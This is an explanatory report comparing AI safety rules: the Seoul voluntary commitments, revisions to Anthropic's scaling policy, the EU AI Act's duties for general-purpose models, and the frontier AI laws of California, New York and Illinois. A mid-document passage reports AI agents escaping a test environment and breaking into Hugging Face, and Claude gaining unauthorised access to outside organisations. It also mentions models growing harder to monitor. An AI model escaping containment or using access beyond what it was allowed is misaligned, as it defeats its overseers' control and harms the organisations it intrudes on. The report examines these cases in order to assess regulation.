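# Binding AI safety rules: which exist today, and whether getting any rule should come first

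## What makes an AI safety rule binding

AI safety rules are requirements on companies that build artificial intelligence, meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some are laws, but many are companies' public promises, which no court or regulator can enforce. Arguments about these rules often start from the claims that no binding rule exists and that people who want safer AI should therefore make getting any binding rule their first priority. If binding rules already exist, people can study how they work and where they fail, and accepting whatever a legislature will pass needs another justification.

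In 2023 the factual claim was close to true. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own AI, in September of that year. The policy was voluntary, and so was the agreement four large developers made that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British testing institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

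Since then the European Union has placed legal duties on developers of the most capable models, California has passed the first American law on catastrophic risks from them, and New York has passed its own. But counting "AI laws" would overstate the change. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The press uses "AI laws" to cover laws on election deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI systems, and very few of the laws enacted deal with the dangers that the safety debate is about.

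### The models and the harms

That debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Developers train it by having computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve the model's output.

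Nobody can measure a model's capability in advance, so lawmakers use the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

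Training compute is a crude stand-in for risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* warns that hundreds of models may exceed the EU threshold within a few years, far more than anyone would call frontier. A fixed threshold can also miss risky models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below California's threshold even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. American state laws also consider company size, placing most of the duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

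American laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define with numerical thresholds. In California, as Singer and Phillips-Robins summarise the statute, it means the possibility that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a system that escapes its developer's control. Companies use the same phrase for larger harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, reserves it for harms on the scale of existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves the statutory definitions to other documents.

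### Six questions to put to any rule

A binding rule is a legal duty in force that a public authority or court can enforce with a sanction. Six questions show whether a rule is binding and, if so, how useful it is.

1. Is it law? A legislature must have adopted it, or an agency acting under a statute. A company policy is not law, however strict it sounds.
2. Is it in force? Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and by March 2026 the state had put its provisions off until at least June 2026. For all that time the statute existed and nobody had to obey those provisions.
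3. Whom does it cover? A developer just under a revenue or computation threshold may owe nothing.
4. What must they do? They may have to publish a document, or they may have to keep a dangerous model off the market.
5. Who checks? It may be the developer, an outside auditor or a public authority. California's lawmakers removed a requirement for third-party audits before they passed their bill.
6. What happens on breach? The answer can be a fine, an order to withdraw a model, a lawsuit, or nothing.

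A rule is binding if it has legal status, has entered into force and carries a sanction. Whether it matters depends on who it covers, what it requires and how compliance is checked. For example, a statute that required three companies to update a web page once a year would be binding but do little good.

Some documents are hard to classify as either binding or voluntary. No company has to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, but a company that does can use it to show that it meets its legal duties. Those duties apply whether or not the company signs, and the code is one way of meeting them.

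Regulation can impose three kinds of duty on AI developers. A disclosure duty requires them to publish or report something, as when a restaurant must list allergens on its menu. A process duty requires them to carry out certain steps, as when a restaurant must check its refrigerators every day and record the temperature. An outcome duty requires the result to meet a standard, as when a restaurant must not serve chicken that contains salmonella, whatever steps the kitchen took.

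A disclosure duty might require an AI developer to publish test results, and a process duty might require it to run the tests or hire an auditor. An outcome duty would forbid it to train, release or use a model that fails a stated safety standard. A developer can fulfil every disclosure and process duty and then release a model that its own published tests show to be dangerous. Only an outcome duty makes that release itself unlawful. Outcome duties are also much harder to write, because they need a stated standard and a way to measure whether a model meets it.

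### Voluntary commitments under the test

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosts of a summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do.

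The pledge's content is surprisingly strong. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a written plan for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That promise is an outcome duty without legal force, and it is stricter than what California's statute requires.

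The Seoul commitments do badly on the other questions. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes them as "voluntary commitments", and they cover only the companies that chose to sign. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in checking, and the document has no provision for breach.

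Companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least part of the pledge, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Late that year, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks.

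*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, as the graders concede, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the standard alone does not explain the low scores. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle to making the frameworks binding. Most of them qualify serious steps, such as a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", so even a regulator with full legal powers would have trouble proving that a company had broken its promise.

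Anthropic's policy had looked like an exception. From 2023 it rested on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as real help in making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Many readers took that as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

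Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards and moved most of the stricter future ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and this commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has the lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

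Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but passing did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models had arrived before the results. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later models, such as security against the most capable states, might be more than any single company could achieve. The underlying problem is one of collective action, because a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals.

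Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but warmed to it because they think candour about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep in practice. They also point out that, from the second version onward, a footnote to the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The old promise was therefore weaker than it looked, and dropping it was probably a smaller loss for safety than some readers think.

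Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body in the company's own structure. No outsider has a veto. Nobody could sue or fine Anthropic for dropping the pledge, because it had never been a legal duty. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and the company itself writes each revision. Not every revision loosened something. According to Anthropic's own history of the changes, version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

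Voluntary restraint can go beyond what the law requires. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this came at a considerable cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and asks for legislation. The steps fail the six questions at the same point as the Seoul pledge and the accord on self-policing that Anthropic and other companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, because Anthropic can lift its pause whenever it chooses.

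### What the laws took from the promises

Defenders of voluntary policies can fairly reply that the binding rules got much of their content from the voluntary ones. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic says the principles behind these policies later helped inform the laws of California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but Williams and Freund, who criticise the company on other points, also call the frameworks a foundation for those laws.

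California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators did not have to invent the framework or prove that a company could operate under one, because a dozen companies had already written their own. People who dismissed those early policies as public relations missed that an unenforceable promise may still serve as a draft of an enforceable rule.

California's statute does not set the standards that a framework must contain, so the company largely writes the duty that the state will later enforce. If the framework is vague, the duty will be too. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. Such a law may also give a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

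Anthropic now meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The framework is the better starting point for finding out what the law requires of the company.

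## The European Union: duties for the most capable general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates particular uses of AI, such as policing or border control. Articles 51 to 56 regulate general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and contain the EU's duties on large-scale risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the wording after the changes of July 2026.

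These articles apply to every "provider", meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Before doing so, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers to the authorities.

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model and its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) free of charge under an open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also have further duties.

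### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Commission guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the EU market significantly. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes for models above 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training computation. Designation lets the EU cover risky models that fall below a fixed threshold, as DeepSeek's did in California,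 but only if the Commission notices them.

The first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of the provider learning that it will. Developers plan the computation for a large training run in advance, so the two weeks can start before training has finished. If the Commission discovers a model that its provider did not report, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

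A provider can contest the classification by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

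The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date. It can also change the threshold without a new statute as the technology advances. That power will matter if hundreds of models pass 10^25 FLOP, because supervising them all would leave less time for the few most dangerous ones.

### What the developer of such a model must do

Article 55 contains four duties. The first is to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. The provider must document the results.

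The second is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which became important in autumn 2026.

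Third, the provider must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Fourth, it must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards.

The four duties in Article 55 are short and general. They do not specify which tests a provider must run, how much risk is too much, or what level of security is adequate. Both a company trying to comply and an official trying to prove a violation would need more detail.

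### The Code of Practice

Most of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

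Signing the code is voluntary, and Article 55 lets a provider rely on a code as evidence of compliance only until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A provider that relies on neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The code has become the usual route because signing it saves a company from inventing and defending its own method.

The code gives companies less protection than a formal standard would. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Act gives signatories of a code no such presumption, so the Commission can still find that they have broken the law. Signing has another advantage, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

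The safety chapter is far more specific than Article 55. A signatory writes a safety framework and then follows a fixed sequence before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks the model could pose, which must always include four: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It tests the model for each risk, normally with independent outside evaluators, and compares the results with its own written criteria for acceptable risk. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning and evidence.

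As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the criteria and judges whether they are met, but under the code it must explain its reasoning to a regulator. A signatory that ignored its own criteria would lose its main evidence that it complies with Article 55, and could then be fined.

The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both companies still have the same legal duties, so Meta must find another way to satisfy the Commission on safety, and xAI must do the same on transparency and copyright.

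The code is easily confused with the law. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told reporters in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The code mentions external experts, but Article 55 of the Act does not. A company that had not signed the code could argue that good internal testing is enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed.

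### When the duties became enforceable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came on the market on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce the duties, so it received information and talked with companies about compliance. The duties were already law, but without a usable sanction they were not binding in the full sense until the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

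The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not its duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules cover sensitive uses in fields such as law enforcement and migration. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Omnibus did not affect the August 2026 powers over models.

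The Omnibus, the EU's simplification package, left the wording of Article 55's duties for frontier developers unchanged. It revised the procedure for assessing codes of practice, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that it clarified the AI Office's supervisory role and expanded its enforcement powers.

### What the Commission can do

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes the AI Office's escalating powers. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can have independent experts evaluate a model and can require access to the model for that purpose. Under Article 93, it can require a company to take specific measures, such as reducing a risk, or in extreme cases to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the market.

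Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules, failing to answer a request or answering misleadingly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and refusing access to a model. The Commission must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

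These penalties are much larger than California's $1 million maximum for violating a safety framework. But the Act punishes prohibited uses of AI more severely than failures to control the risks of the most capable models. Under Article 99, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a company that uses AI in a prohibited way can owe up to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

### From August to December 2026

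The Commission took its first formal step, sending requests for information, within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

According to Mondaq, the requests fell into two groups. Developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about model security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. More than thirty companies that had not published a proper training summary or joined the AI Office's informal talks received requests about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that the thirty companies were asked about safety, which seems to merge the two groups. The figure is better evidence of the Commission's interest in copyright than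 of the scale of its safety work.

Companies probably had to answer these requests, though a reluctant company could use the requests' title to argue otherwise. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies misleadingly. For models, however, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request and has no exception for simple ones. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

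The AI Office then faced its first hard cases, two incidents from the summer involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, so the model had real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

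On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act offered any remedy. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier's statement had no legal effect on either company.

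The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

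On 6 November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

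In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced formal proceedings against either company or fined anyone over the incidents. Headlines since October had called its inquiries an investigation, which is fair in everyday language.

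Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information. Political pressure may slow the next step. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the Commission, which would decide on a fine, also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. An independent agency would be less exposed to that pressure.

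### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The incidents exposed a dispute about what the Act covers. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover anything that happens in a laboratory before release, including a model's escape.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

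The text partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from "the development" of a model, and that phrase would have little meaning if everything before release were exempt. A company could answer that the duty begins at release and then covers risks from earlier development. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a model that has escaped onto the internet is certainly operating in those conditions. But nobody planned the escape as a test, so that wording does not fit the case well.

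It is clearer that the exemption covers only work before a model goes on the market, so a company cannot use it for later tests of a model it already sells. The exemption matters most for the dangers that most worry safety researchers, because a model that can escape its developer's control can do so before any customer has used it. On the official's reading, the Commission can punish a company after an escape but cannot enforce standards for the test environment beforehand. The threat of a fine may still lead companies to build better test environments.

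### The EU's duties under the six questions

The model duties are binding law, in force for models released since August 2025, and a breach can lead to a fine or an order to withdraw a model. They cover more developers than the American state laws because the computation threshold is lower and there is no revenue requirement. The main gap is models used only internally. A developer outside the EU that keeps its best model for internal use has not placed it on the EU market, so the duties may not apply to that model.

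The EU's rules are weaker on who checks compliance. Developers run their own evaluations and report their own incidents, and the AI Office can follow up with its own tests. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Virkkunen acknowledged in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Even honest reporting could therefore miss some incidents. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

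The Act gives developers disclosure duties (notification, documentation and incident reports) and process duties (evaluation and risk assessment). The duty to mitigate comes closest to an outcome duty, because a company that finds a serious risk must act on it. But the Act does not state how far the company must reduce the risk, and a developer needs no permission before it releases a model. The cybersecurity duty does require a result, "adequate" protection, but it covers the security of the model and its hardware, not whether the model is safe to release.

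An order under Article 93 can create something like an outcome duty for a single model. Once the Commission has ordered a company to withdraw the model, the company can be fined for leaving it on sale. But officials must first learn of the danger and gather enough evidence to justify the order, and the model may be in use the whole time. The safety chapter of the code applies earlier, because signatories promise not to release a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but each company sets its own standard for what is unacceptable. The Act has no general rule against releasing a model that fails a safety standard set by the EU.

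## California, New York and Illinois: the first American frontier laws

Three American states have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Like the EU's AI Act, these laws don't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's most important duties don't apply until 2028. New York's legislature passed a ban on dangerous releases in 2025 but dropped it in a deal with the governor before it could take effect.

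### Whom California's law covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, the year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He presented the new law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

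AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which puts developers in two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes later training that adapts or improves the model, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training ends. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

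SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales could train the most capable model in the world, skip the report, and owe no fine under the law. The laboratory's reporting duties are therefore not binding by this report's definition, unless another law supplies a sanction.

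California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them.

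SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be what kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If criminals used a model to commit ten thousand separate frauds worth $200,000 each, the definition would probably not cover the $2 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and lawful federal government activity is exempt.

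Another exclusion covers information that anyone could already find in similar form outside an AI model. This matters most for biological weapons, where a developer could argue that its model only repeats what is in textbooks. The argument is weaker for a model that gathers scattered facts, corrects a beginner's mistakes and suggests the next step, because no textbook does that.

### The framework and the release report

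A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the resulting mitigations, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and review before release. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

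The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. California goes further than the EU on internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. A company that has not assessed these risks has no summary to send, though it might then be in breach of its own framework.

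The release report is due by the time a new model comes out. It must give the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it can lawfully report that none did. Companies can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that many of them already publish. They can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, provided they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

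The ban on false statements could be more useful than the report. The ban covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models, and what a large developer says about following its framework. It does not apply to statements a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or order its withdrawal, so the state will often depend on insiders to learn of a violation. The law protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence them by contract or retaliate against them if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority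 over the problem.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees can file reports anonymously. An employee who files one gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports each quarter, unless a report accuses one of them.

The rules of proof favour the employee. Someone who sues must show that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. But an engineer on a product team who happens to notice a danger is probably not a covered employee, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

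Fines under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident, or breaking its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. Multiple violations could bring the total above $1 million, but SB 53 does not specify whether a company that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty.

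### What New York took out of its own law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the timeline in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

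The amendment replaced most of the act with California's text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out what changed:

- The original banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendment removed the ban.
- It also removed an annual audit by an independent third party.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.
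- A section protecting employees and contractors who report safety concerns disappeared.
- The original covered developers by what they spent on computing: more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment uses California's revenue test, so the rich laboratory with no sales drops out of New York's heavier duties too.

Some of the changes made the law stronger. The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 people to just over 50, and developers must publish a report with each new model, which the original did not require.

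The ban is the biggest loss, because it was an outcome duty. Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly fair, since a company could not have known in advance how much risk a court would call unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors, drivers and manufacturers. Lawmakers could have answered the complaint by defining the standard more closely instead of deleting the ban.

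### Where New York still differs from California

The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge, funded by a fee on large frontier developers. More importantly, the department can make rules, so New York could tighten its law without another vote in the legislature. Cooley notes that the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", and that California's agency has no comparable power. The department is also an active regulator with experience handling reports of cyber incidents.

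New York's framework duty differs from California's by a few words. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. In New York, the office must also agree before a developer can send summaries of internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California the developer decides. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

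No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and points of contact, not safety, although the office can require more information. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which adds up to $365,000 over a year.

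New York now offers whistleblowers less protection than California does, because its amended act has no protection specifically for employees of frontier developers. The act also exempts universities in the state that do academic research on AI, and it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This location requirement will rarely matter for a product sold nationwide, but it could exclude a model that a company in another state uses only internally.

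All of this applies from 1 January 2027. As in California, only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and only large developers face the fine.

### Illinois and the annual audit

California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. Illinois adopted them about three months after New York's decision, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift away from relying on what developers report about themselves.

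The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its text from California's law, including the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million and the definition of catastrophic risk, but adds an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and reports.

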